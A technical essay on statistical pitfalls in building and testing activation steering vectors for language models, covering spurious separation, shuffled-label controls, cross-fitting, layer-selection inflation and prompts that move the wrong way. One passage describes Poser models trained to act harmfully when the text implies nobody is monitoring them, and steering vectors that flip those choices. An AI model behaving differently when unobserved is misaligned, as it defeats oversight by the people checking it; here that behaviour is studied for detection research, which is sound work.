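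Where the classifier's direction differs from the mean difference, it isn't necessarily closer to the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) considers statements that vary in both truth and an unrelated feature. If the directions for truth and the other feature aren't at right angles, logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction because this reduces the scatter from the other feature. The mean difference doesn't tilt, provided the feature is equally common among true and false statements. In the paper's experiments, mean-difference probes were about as accurate as the alternatives, including on new kinds of data, and their directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

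To support a claim about a steering vector, researchers should report the projection onto that vector. It's still worth fitting LDA or logistic regression on the same construction prompts, freezing it, and scoring it on the same held-out activations. If the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.93 and the vector reaches 0.81, the behaviour is readable at that layer, but the vector is a mediocre way to read it. If both score near 0.5, researchers should check the token position and the labels before concluding that the model has no linear representation of the behaviour at that layer.

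## Measuring how far a vector fits its own construction prompts

As shown earlier, a mean-difference vector separates its own construction prompts on average even when the labels are random. A researcher can ignore this built-in gap if it adds 0.1 to d′, but a gap that adds 3 makes the construction score useless as evidence. The size of the gap depends on the number of prompts and on how the activations scatter.

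### Separation from random labels

Take $n$ independent positive prompts and $n$ independent negative ones. Let $\delta$ be the true difference, meaning the difference between the group means that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each group, the same for both. Each sample mean misses its true mean by a random error with covariance Σ/n, so $v = \delta + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has covariance 2Σ/n. The vector's expected squared length is therefore

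$$E\lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. Errors in the coordinates can be positive or negative, but their squares all add to the length.

If the labels mean nothing, $\delta = 0$, and the gap between the construction means is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$. Dividing by the scatter of the projections turns this into d′. The error tends to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and the variance along it is about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. This gives

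$$d' \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{\text{eff}}}{n}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. It equals 4,096 if activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, but drops to 26 if one direction has a variance of 1,000 and the others each have a variance of 1.

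With a hypothetical $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 100, random labels on 20 prompts per group give a d′ of about 3.2 and an AUROC of about 0.99. With 250 prompts per group, d′ falls to about 0.9 and AUROC to about 0.74. On new prompts, the expected signed gap is zero in both cases because the two groups have the same true mean.

The formula for d′ is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio, and because it assumes roughly normal scatter. It works best when $d_{\text{eff}}$ is large. If a few directions dominate, the spurious gap varies a lot from one set of prompts to the next.

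A real difference adds to the spurious one. In the next table, activations have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and the true difference is either zero or 2 units long. A perfect vector for the 2-unit difference would have a d′ of 2.

| True difference | Prompts per group | Construction d′ (AUROC) | Expected held-out d′ (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3.16 (0.99) | 0 (0.50) |
| None | 250 | 0.89 (0.74) | 0 (0.50) |
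| 2 units | 20 | 3.74 (1.00) | 1.07 (0.78) |
| 2 units | 250 | 2.19 (0.94) | 1.83 (0.90) |

The worthless vector from 20 prompts has a higher construction score than the good vector from 250. When there is a real difference, adding prompts lowers the construction score and raises the held-out score, so a falling construction score is not a reason to stop collecting data. The same formula may explain why raw differences shrank as samples grew in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the study of 50 behaviours.

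Plugging a sample covariance into the formula for $d_{\text{eff}}$ underestimates it, because a small sample doesn't cover all the directions in which activations vary. If the true value is 100, a sample of 100 activations gives about 50, and a sample of 500 gives about 83. Shuffling the labels, described below, measures the spurious separation without estimating $d_{\text{eff}}$.

### What changes with matched pairs

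Most steering datasets use matched pairs, so the positive and negative prompts are not independent. The covariance Γ of the differences within pairs then sets the spurious gap:

$$E\lVert v\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma)}{n}.$$

For independent prompts, Γ equals 2Σ and the two formulas agree. When both prompts in a pair contain the same question, much of the variation from the question cancels in the subtraction, so Γ is smaller. If the two prompts share 80% of their variance in every direction, Γ is 0.4Σ. With $d_{\text{eff}} = 100$, the spurious d′ then falls from 3.2 to 1.4 for 20 pairs, and from 0.9 to 0.4 for 250 pairs.

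Matching doesn't help if the score is the share of pairs in which the positive prompt projects higher than its partner. It reduces both the spurious mean of the differences within pairs and their scatter, and the two reductions cancel. In this example, with 20 pairs and random labels, the "positive" prompt would still project higher in about 99% of pairs.

### Subtracting the noise from the vector's length

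Neuroscientists found the same bias when measuring how far apart two patterns of brain activity are. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, explain that squaring the distance also squares the noise, so the estimated distance stays above zero even if the true one is zero. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) gives the bias as the measurement variance of the difference. For a steering vector, this bias is the term $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$.

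Both papers remove the bias by estimating the difference from separate sets of data and multiplying the estimates. A researcher can split the questions in half, build a vector from each half, and take the dot product $v_A \cdot v_B$. The two errors are independent, so the product equals $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ on average. It can be negative, and should be about half the time if there is no true difference.

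There is a way to do this without splitting the data. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, compare it with a correction that subtracts the average distance within the two conditions from the average distance between them. In their simulations, this was slightly more accurate for squared Euclidean distances at intermediate noise levels. For independent prompts it reduces to

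$$\lVert v\rVert^2 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S^{+}) + \mathrm{tr}(S^{-})}{n},$$

where $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$ are the sample covariance matrices of the two groups. The traces require only the variance of each coordinate, so the calculation takes a line or two of code. For matched pairs, the researcher subtracts the trace of the sample covariance of the pair differences, divided by $n$.

In the table's examples with a real difference, the squared length averages 14 with 20 prompts per group and 4.8 with 250. The correction brings both averages back to the true value of 4, but a single corrected estimate still has a standard deviation of about 1.9 with 20 prompts per group and about 0.4 with 250.

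The corrected value divided by $\lVert v\rVert^2$ estimates the fraction of the vector's squared length that is real rather than sampling noise. This fraction is 4/14, or 29%, for the small sample and 83% for the large one. The gap on held-out prompts should be about the same fraction of the gap on construction prompts, if both sets come from the same kind of text.

### Comparing construction and held-out scores

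The first check is to report d′ for both the construction prompts and the held-out prompts. It starts with held-out prompts that ask new questions in the construction prompts' wording, so that unfamiliar phrasing doesn't add to the drop in d′.

Small differences between the two scores may be due to chance. With 60 held-out prompts per group, a d′ of 1.83 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the drop from 2.19 to 1.83 in the table would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

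### Cross-fitting by question and by paraphrase

Cross-fitting lets a researcher with few prompts use all of them to both build and test vectors, without testing any vector on the prompts used to build it. With 200 questions, the researcher might make ten groups of 20, build a vector from nine groups, project the tenth onto it, and repeat until each group has been held out once. Each round needs its own centre and scale, computed from the nine groups. Because the ten vectors differ slightly, it is simplest to calculate d′ within each round and average the results.

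Both members of a matched pair must stay on the same side of the split, as must all paraphrases of a question. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, uses "pseudoreplication" to mean treating related observations as independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In a steering study, the usual form would be counting 20 questions in ten wordings as 200 independent pairs. If almost all the noise comes from the questions, the effective sample size is still close to 20. In the earlier example with independent groups, a researcher who assumed a sample size of 200 would expect a spurious d′ of 1.0, when the real figure is about 3.2.

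The researcher should then repeat the cross-fitting with whole wordings left out instead of whole questions, and finally with both left out together.

Cross-fitting slightly underestimates how well the final vector separates held-out prompts, because the final vector is built from all the data and each cross-fitted vector from only part of it. For the 2-unit difference with 20 prompts per group, the final vector has an expected held-out d′ of 1.07. Ten-fold cross-fitting would give about 1.03, and splitting the data in half would give 0.82. Cross-fitting also can't replace the held-out set if the researcher used the cross-fitted scores to choose a layer or reword the prompts, since every prompt has then influenced those choices.

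### Rebuilding the vector from shuffled labels

The third check compares the vector with vectors built from shuffled labels. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* describes this procedure, called DiProPerm. Its opening example uses two samples of 50 points from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. A classifier trained on the original labels separates the two samples very well, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels separate the shuffled groups just as well.

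For a steering vector, the procedure is as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels. With matched pairs, swap positive and negative at random within each pair, and swap all the paraphrases of a question together.
2. Rebuild the vector from the shuffled labels and project the same prompts onto it.
3. Record the gap between the means and d′, and repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original vector.

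This uses the stored activations, so it requires no extra runs of the model. For each shuffle, the researcher must repeat every choice that depended on the labels. For example, if they picked the layer with the highest d′, they must pick the best layer again using the shuffled labels.

The gap is a safer measure than d′ for the comparison in step 4. The DiProPerm paper proves that shuffling gives a valid test of whether two means differ if the statistic is the gap along the mean difference, the data are normal and the groups are equal in size. The test can fail if the statistic is the gap divided by the scatter. In one of the paper's examples, two groups had the same mean but different distributions, and the scaled gap was unusually high compared with its shuffled values, although the unscaled gap was not.

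This happens because each prompt contributes to its own group's average, which shifts its projection towards that group's side. The shift is larger for prompts that lie far from the mean. Within a real group the shift is roughly uniform, but a shuffled group mixes prompts from the more varied and less varied groups, so the projections spread out and d′ falls. Flattering instructions could easily produce more varied activations than neutral ones, so d′ for the real groups might exceed its shuffled values even if the two means were identical.

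In the example with a 2-unit difference and 250 prompts per group, shuffled labels would give a d′ of about 0.9, so the real score of 2.19 would stand out clearly. With 20 prompts per group, shuffled labels would give about 3.2, varying by about 0.4, so a real score of 3.74 would hardly stand out. Yet that vector's expected d′ on held-out prompts is 1.07. A failed shuffle test on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the vector is worthless.

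Shuffled-label vectors are also useful as controls in steering tests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random Gaussian vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before testing any answer format. Those controls show whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. However, a Gaussian vector mostly points in directions where activations barely vary. With 4,096 dimensions and a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 100, the variance of activations along a typical shuffled-label vector from independent prompts is about 41 times the variance along a typical Gaussian vector. The shuffled-label vector is therefore a more demanding control, because it differs from the steering vector only in the meaning of its labels.

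### A real difference in the wrong thing

All of these checks are designed to detect chance differences in the sampled prompts, and they can miss a consistent difference unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose every flattering prompt is longer than its candid partner, and the vector captures only length. Shuffling the labels removes the consistent length difference, so the real vector easily beats the shuffled ones. If the held-out prompts follow the same pattern, the vector also passes the held-out test and cross-fitting.

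*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) planted such a difference by giving the construction data a skewed mix of topics. This reduced the score of one steering method, GMC, by 46% on AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues. The paper's own method kept 88% of the score it had with balanced data. It looks for directions that contain variation in the target texts but not a typical class of unwanted variation, then keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along them. It needs no topic labels, so the researcher doesn't have to notice the skew.

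The best way to test a suspected difference between the positive and negative prompts is to reverse it. If the flattering prompts used to build the vector were longer than the candid ones, the researcher writes short flattering prompts and long candid ones and projects them onto the frozen vector. If the vector tracks flattery, the flattering prompts should still score higher. If it tracks only length, d′ should become negative, which is another reason to keep its sign. This test works only for differences that someone has thought of, such as length, topic or politeness, and shuffling doesn't identify which others to test.

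### Circular analysis in neuroscience

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes the mistake of "double dipping", which is using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. The paper counts weighting as a continuous form of selection. A steering vector weights thousands of coordinates by how much they differ between the construction groups, so scoring it on those groups is double dipping.

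Their best example shows that an analysis can be circular even when the data are split into training and test sets. They used brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects, and tried to decode which judgement each person was making. They first used all the data to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between any two conditions. They then split the data, using the odd-numbered runs for training and the even-numbered runs for testing. Decoding accuracy was above 90% on both the brain scans and random numbers.

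Selecting the voxels without the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real data, decoding of the judgement also fell to chance, while decoding of the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The judgement result had come entirely from the selection, and the category result was real but exaggerated. A steering study makes the same mistake if it picks a layer using every prompt and then cross-fits only the vector.

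Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They do not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since some distortions may have been small and some main claims did not depend on the affected result. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results", which is worrying because researchers and reviewers have little incentive to question a clean plot.

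Later decisions about the data can also be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the examples of forming subgroups or removing outliers by a criterion related to the outcome. A researcher who drops prompts as bad examples because they project on the wrong side will raise d′ whether or not the vector is any good.

### Whether Braun's separation scores are circular

Braun defines d′ over the activations used to build the steering vector, so it would be circular as a measure of detection. But Braun's main claim is that a higher construction d′ is associated with larger steering effects and fewer prompts that shift in the wrong direction, and those effects were measured on separate prompts.

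Fitting the construction prompts cannot by itself make d′ correlate with steering results on different prompts. It would more likely weaken the correlation by adding noise to d′. However, $d_{\text{eff}}$ may differ between datasets, and this may cause part of the correlation. In that case, d′ would still predict steering, but only partly because it measures true separation.

Braun also found that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, as measured by their average cosine with the vector. This score is also biased slightly upward, because each difference contributes to the vector. If the differences were pure noise, the cosine would average about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.06 for Braun's 250 pairs and 0.22 for 20. Comparing each difference with a vector built from the other pairs removes the bias.

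Construction d′ is therefore a sensible thing to compute early, as a forecast of which behaviours will respond to steering.

### The best of 32 layers

Choosing the setting with the highest score tends to overstate its performance, even when every individual score is unbiased. If 32 layers are equally good and their measured scores have independent normal errors, the highest error averages about 2.1 standard errors. With 50 validation questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the top-scoring layer would look almost 15 points better than it is, on average. Trying five multipliers at each layer makes 160 settings and raises the expected inflation to about 2.7 standard errors.

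Real layers have correlated errors, since the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next and every layer is tested on the same questions. If each pair of layers has an error correlation of 0.8, the inflation for 32 layers falls to about 0.9 standard errors. The inflation is also smaller when one layer is truly much better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which layer scores highest. Measuring the chosen layer on prompts that were not used to choose it removes the inflation in every case.

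*Sweep Less, Steer More* rightly uses construction fit to shortlist layers, then tests steering on held-out questions. It builds vectors from 300 questions per behaviour and ranks 22 layers by construction d′. It then uses 50 other questions to choose among the top layers and five multipliers, and reports accuracy on a further 50. The experiments cover five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Steering only at the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83% of the improvement from a full search, with 5 steered runs instead of 110. Choosing among the top three layers recovered 97% with 15 runs.

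The medians leave out the cases where steering did not improve on the unsteered model, and they don't show where the ranking picked a poor layer. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, steering at the top-ranked layer raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.72, but the full search found a layer that reached 0.96. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the top-ranked layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82. With 50 test questions, a gap of 0.04 is two questions, so the comparison between the two selection methods is less precise than it looks from the percentages.

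Construction d′ can still rank layers usefully if it overstates separation by a similar amount at every layer, but the amount may differ between layers. With 300 independent prompts per group, the spurious part of d′ is 0.8 at a layer with a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 100 and 1.6 at a layer with a $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 400. Matched pairs reduce both figures. Researchers could instead rank layers by how far d′ exceeds its average under shuffled labels, which requires no extra model runs.

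### How many prompts are enough

By the formula for matched pairs, the squared cosine between the computed vector and the true difference is about

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Gamma)/n}.$$

In the example with a 2-unit difference and 80% shared variance, tr(Γ) is 40, and it takes 90 pairs to reach a squared cosine of 0.9 (a cosine of about 0.95). If the true difference were half as long, it would take 360 pairs, so no single sample size can suit every behaviour. This is consistent with Braun's experiments, in which vectors for the more steerable behaviours generally stabilised with fewer pairs.

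Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested how the number of examples used to build a steering vector affects its performance in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about personality, politics and safety-related behaviours. Vectors built from about 160 examples worked almost as well as those built from the full set of about 800. In a finer comparison that started from a single example, performance levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples.

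Those results average over behaviours, so some behaviours may need many more examples. The test questions came from the same dataset as the construction questions. When Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions that resembled realistic user prompts, the vectors had no obvious effect, even those built from the full set. The plateau at 80 to 100 examples therefore marks the point where sampling error becomes small, but more examples of the same kind cannot help a vector whose construction questions differ too much from the prompts it is used on.

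Vectors built from fewer examples also hurt general performance more. At a strength of 2, a vector from one example lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 30.7% relative to the unsteered model, and lowered the 70B model's score by 60.0%. With 89 examples, the 8B model scored 3.7% higher than without steering, and the 70B model scored 8.4% lower. Hao and colleagues explain that averaging over examples removes noise and unrelated features from the vector.

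The vector's length probably contributes too. In the matched-pair example, the typical length is 6.6 for a vector built from one pair and 2.1 for a vector built from 89 pairs. Without rescaling, the same multiplier would push activations about three times as far with the one-pair vector.

### Vectors optimised on one example

Some vectors built from a single example generalise. The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors made by optimisation instead of subtraction. The method adjusts the vector until the steered model gives a chosen completion a high or low probability on one prompt.

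The experiment used a model from Poser, a test set of models that other researchers had deliberately trained to behave well or badly. This model chooses a harmful action in role-play scenarios when the text implies that nobody is monitoring it, and a harmless one otherwise. The researchers trained each vector on a single scenario in which the model behaved well. On the test scenarios, adding the best vector changed 93.4% of the harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. Poser's creators had tried mean-difference vectors built only from scenarios with good behaviour, but both adding and subtracting them produced harmful choices.

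This is consistent with the derivation above, which applies to mean differences. A difference between two activations includes everything that distinguishes the two prompts, whether or not it affects the answer. Optimisation trains the vector through the model's later computation, so it doesn't favour components that leave the output unchanged. It can still find a vector that works only for the prompt it was trained on, and the post reports that results varied considerably with the training example.

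The figures of 93.4% and 83.4% are for the best of several vectors, which the post identifies by test results. They show that a single example can be enough, but they overstate what to expect from a randomly chosen one. More reassuringly, the median vector among those with the largest norm also performed well.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that researchers normally search for a separate multiplier for each optimised vector, which requires sampling hundreds of steered responses. They instead train the multiplier together with the direction and search only over training settings, once for each layer of a model. This removes one opportunity to pick a lucky result for each new vector, but the vector and its multiplier can still overfit the training examples, and only testing on new prompts can show whether they do.

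## Testing whether the vector changes behaviour on held-out prompts

Projecting held-out activations onto the vector tests only whether it detects the behaviour. To test whether the vector causes the behaviour, a researcher adds the frozen vector to the model's activations while the model answers held-out prompts, then measures how the answers change. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 40 datasets and two models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found that a vector that shifts behaviour in the intended direction on average can still shift it in the opposite direction on many individual prompts. Braun later adopted their measures.

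### The steerability curve

Each test question offers two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and the prompt stops just before the answer. At that point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score that it then converts into a probability. The logit difference is

$$m = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-}),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^{-}$ is the other one. Counting only these two tokens, the probability of the behaviour is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. A logit difference of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73%, and 4 means 98%.

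Both measures rank answers in the same order but can give different impressions of an effect. Increasing the logit difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while an increase from 4 to 5 raises it by about 1. Tan and colleagues use the logit difference because it probably responds more linearly to changes in activations. Someone who wants to know how often the answer will change needs the probability, so both are worth reporting.

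The logit difference compares only the two answer letters, so it can rise even if a large multiplier makes the model start its reply with nonsense. Tan and colleagues found that these letters consistently had the highest logits in their multiple-choice format. A researcher who uses larger multipliers should repeat that check at each multiplier.

The test then has five steps:

1. Fix the multipliers in advance, including zero and some negative values. Tan and colleagues used −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.
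2. Run every held-out prompt at every multiplier and record the logit difference.
3. Plot the mean logit difference against the multiplier.
4. Fit a straight line to that curve by least squares. Its slope is the vector's steerability. Fit a line to each prompt's own scores too.
5. Report the distribution of the individual slopes and the share below zero.

If the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the slope is

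$$s = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, \bar{m}(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

where $\bar{m}(\lambda_k)$ is the mean logit difference at multiplier $\lambda_k$. The slope of the mean curve equals the average of the individual slopes, provided every prompt gets the same multipliers.

For the seven multipliers above, the denominator is 7, and the two outermost multipliers contribute 4.5 of it. The slope therefore depends heavily on the ends of the range, where curves are most likely to bend. Tan and colleagues recomputed steerability over several ranges and found consistent trends, so bending probably did little harm in their data. In other data, it can make the slope misleading. If a behaviour scores 20, 50, 70, 50 and 20 at multipliers of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the fitted slope is zero, even though a multiplier of 2 raises the score by 50 points. A report of the slope therefore needs to include the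 plot.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

The next table gives invented logit differences for four held-out questions about flattery.

| Question | Flattering answer | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | B | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | A | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Mean | | −0.1 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

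On questions 3 and 4, adding the vector makes the model less likely to flatter the user. Tan and colleagues call such prompts anti-steerable. The mean still rises steadily, so a paper that plotted only the mean would report that the vector works.

Most of their datasets come from a public collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 behaviours. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. They used the validation questions to choose the layer, which was 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The slopes for individual prompts varied widely for every behaviour, and on several datasets nearly half of the test prompts were anti-steerable.

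The share of negative slopes can be near one half for two reasons. A useless vector shifts behaviour on each prompt slightly in an arbitrary direction, so all the slopes are small and about half are negative. A vector may also have strong, opposite effects on two groups of prompts. Telling these cases apart requires the full distribution of slopes. Tan and colleagues found that the individual slopes often formed two clusters on datasets with low typical steerability, such as myopic reward, and that one cluster was negative in some of these datasets.

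*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* confirms that steering vectors move some test prompts the wrong way across different styles of construction prompt. With seven prompt types and 36 datasets, the share of test prompts that moved the wrong way ranged from 29% to 43% by prompt type and from 3% to 50% by dataset. Even on the six most steerable datasets, where the mean shift was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts moved the wrong way.

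Raising the multiplier is unlikely to fix this. If individual effects follow a normal distribution, a third of them are negative when their mean is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. The mean would have to be 1.64 standard deviations above zero to reduce that share to 5%. But as long as the model responds linearly, doubling the multiplier doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the share of negative effects stays the same.

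Braun calls a prompt anti-steerable if a multiplier of 1 lowers its logit difference, while Tan and colleagues require a negative slope over the whole range of multipliers. A prompt with logit differences of −1, 0.5 and 0.2 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1 has a slope of 0.6, so only Braun's definition counts it, because adding the vector lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.2. Braun's definition suits someone who only adds the vector and never subtracts it. Both definitions treat a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 3, so a careful report also gives the share of prompts that fell by more than a stated amount and the share whose preferred answer flipped. It should also split the prompts by their unsteered score, since Im and Li found that steering can worsen results on prompts where the model already shows the behaviour.

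### The position of the answer

In the invented table, the slope averages 1.7 when the flattering answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. Suppose the behaviour contributes $h$ to the slope, and the letter contributes $g$ when the flattering answer is B and $-g$ when it is A. Then $h + g = 1.7$ and $h - g = -0.5$, which gives $h = 0.6$ and $g = 1.1$, so the vector pushes more strongly towards the letter B than towards the flattering answer. Whether the flattering answer is A or B accounts for 90% of the variance in the slopes.

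Tan and colleagues found effects of this kind in real models. They had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so a preference for one letter should have cancelled out of the vector. Yet steering worked better when the positive answer was B on a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, and when it was A on a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. On yes-or-no questions, steering generally worked better towards "Yes". The choice of positive letter or word explained much of the variance on some datasets, but most of the variance on others remained unexplained.

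Language models also have a better-known bias towards particular answer letters. This bias raises the logit of B, for example, both with and without steering, so it cancels when the researcher measures the change from steering. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the change itself depends on the letter, so recalibrating the model's answers would not remove the effect.

So far there are only conjectures about why balanced data do not prevent this. Balancing cancels the letter's effect on activations only if that effect is equally large in both halves of the data, and it may not be. In the first example of this kind, the two differences $(2, 4)$ and $(2, -4)$ averaged to $(2, 0)$. If the second had been $(2, -3)$, the average would have been $(2, 0.5)$, which pushes a little towards B. Alternatively, the vector may contain no letter component, but later layers may respond to it differently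 depending on the order of the options.

Researchers can measure the letter effect by asking every held-out question twice, with the options swapped, and reporting a slope for each order. Averaging the two slopes removes the letter effect from the overall result. Without the swap, the mean slope depends on how often each letter is the flattering answer. If B were the flattering answer in 80% of the invented questions, the mean slope would be 1.26 instead of 0.6.

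### Steering under changed instructions

Tan and colleagues tested vectors under new conditions by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour, either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. For a dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, the negative instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans." They applied vectors built with the ordinary prompt to questions where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In a harder test, they built the vector from prompts whose system message encouraged the behaviour and applied it to questions where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

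The rank correlation between steerability under the original prompts and under the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Behaviours that steer well with familiar prompts therefore tend to steer well with new ones. However, slopes were lower on average under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, because it would be perfect even if every slope fell by half.

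To measure that loss directly, Tan and colleagues define relative steerability:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}.$$

The numerator is the slope on type B prompts for a vector built from type A prompts. The denominator is the slope on the same prompts for a vector built from type B prompts. A value of 1 means that the type A vector works as well on type B prompts as the type B vector does.

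The ratio of the imported slope to the native slope becomes unreliable when the native vector has little effect. If the imported slope is 1.0 and the native slope is 2.0 ± 0.1, the ratio lies between 0.48 and 0.53. If the slopes are 0.10 and 0.20, the same error puts the ratio anywhere from 0.33 to 1.0, and an error of more than 0.2 can make it negative. The ratio is also misleading when both slopes are negative. Slopes of −0.3 and −0.6 give a ratio of 0.5, which looks like half-successful transfer even though both vectors shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

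Tan and colleagues dropped cases with a baseline slope below 0.25 when they analysed relative steerability. That is sensible, but it limits the result to behaviours that can be steered at baseline. Researchers who use the ratio should say how many cases they dropped and give both slopes for every behaviour.

In the remaining cases, vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The rank correlation between relative steerability and the difference in unsteered behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Tan and colleagues consider this a practical problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. However, the correlations are too weak to predict reliably how well a vector will transfer in any single case.

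Steerability under the original prompts also had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation could arise because neither model represents some behaviours along a usable direction, but it could also come from badly written questions, since both models received the same ones. A poor choice of layer is a less likely cause, because when Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the datasets that steered worst, the best layer was the same for almost all of them.

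### Scoring written answers

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people ultimately care about written replies, but they test multiple-choice answers because these are easier to score objectively and because earlier work found that the two are generally correlated. One exception is the vectors of Hao and colleagues, which worked on multiple-choice questions but had no obvious effect on realistic user prompts.

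Because a written reply has no pair of answer tokens to compare, it needs a score for the behaviour from a person or model that doesn't know which replies the researcher steered. It also needs separate scores for coherence and relevance. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had GPT-4.1 give each of these scores from 0 to 100, with a separate request for each score and a rubric for each behaviour. They treated a score as missing if the judge refused or put less than 25% of its probability on numbers. The researcher needs to count missing scores for each condition, because the judge may fail to score the replies that steering has garbled.

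Counting words associated with the behaviour takes less compute than using a judge, but it can give a high score to a model whose output has degraded. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector for explaining things by analogy. The direction for the word "imagine" made up about 10% of the vector's length in Gemma 2 9B. At a multiplier of 2, the model repeated "imagine" 37 to 40 times, and the judge's quality score fell from 3.0 to 1.4. A count of analogy words would have ranked this among the strongest results in the study. Removing the directions of such words from the vector cut the repetitions to between 3 and 6.

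Xu's main measure is the harmonic mean of three scores from 1 to 5, for the quality of the analogy, fluency, and whether the reply answers the question. The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3.67 but a harmonic mean of 2.14, so a vector can't score well if it produces elaborate analogies in replies that ignore the question.

Xu also had 15 people rate the analogies in three models' replies about 30 concepts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with those of the judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. But the human ratings averaged 1.32 for unsteered replies and 3.16 for steered ones, a gap of 1.84. The judge's averages for the same models on the full test set were about 2.7 and 3.3, a gap of 0.6. A score of 1 meant "no analogy", so the judge probably scored plain technical replies too high and made steering look less effective than it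 was. Checking a judge against people therefore requires comparing their average scores as well as their rankings.

### Random vectors of equal length

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its output. To test whether the steering vector's direction matters, researchers also add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and token positions, with the same multipliers.

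Xu's test used Gemma 2 9B and explanations of 300 held-out concepts.

| Condition | Combined score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Technical prompt, no steering | 3.22 |
| Technical prompt, random vectors | about 3.22 |
| Technical prompt, analogy vector, multiplier 1 | 3.94 |
| Prompt that asks for an analogy, no steering | 4.54 |

The direction clearly mattered, but Xu describes the control incompletely. The paper doesn't give the number of random vectors. The main text describes them as equal in length, but the appendix mentions only that they had the same number of dimensions. Xu also reports the score for whichever of five multipliers did best on the test prompts themselves. If the standard error is at most 0.06 and the errors are independent, that choice would inflate the score by about 0.07 on average, which is far too little to explain a gain of 0.72.

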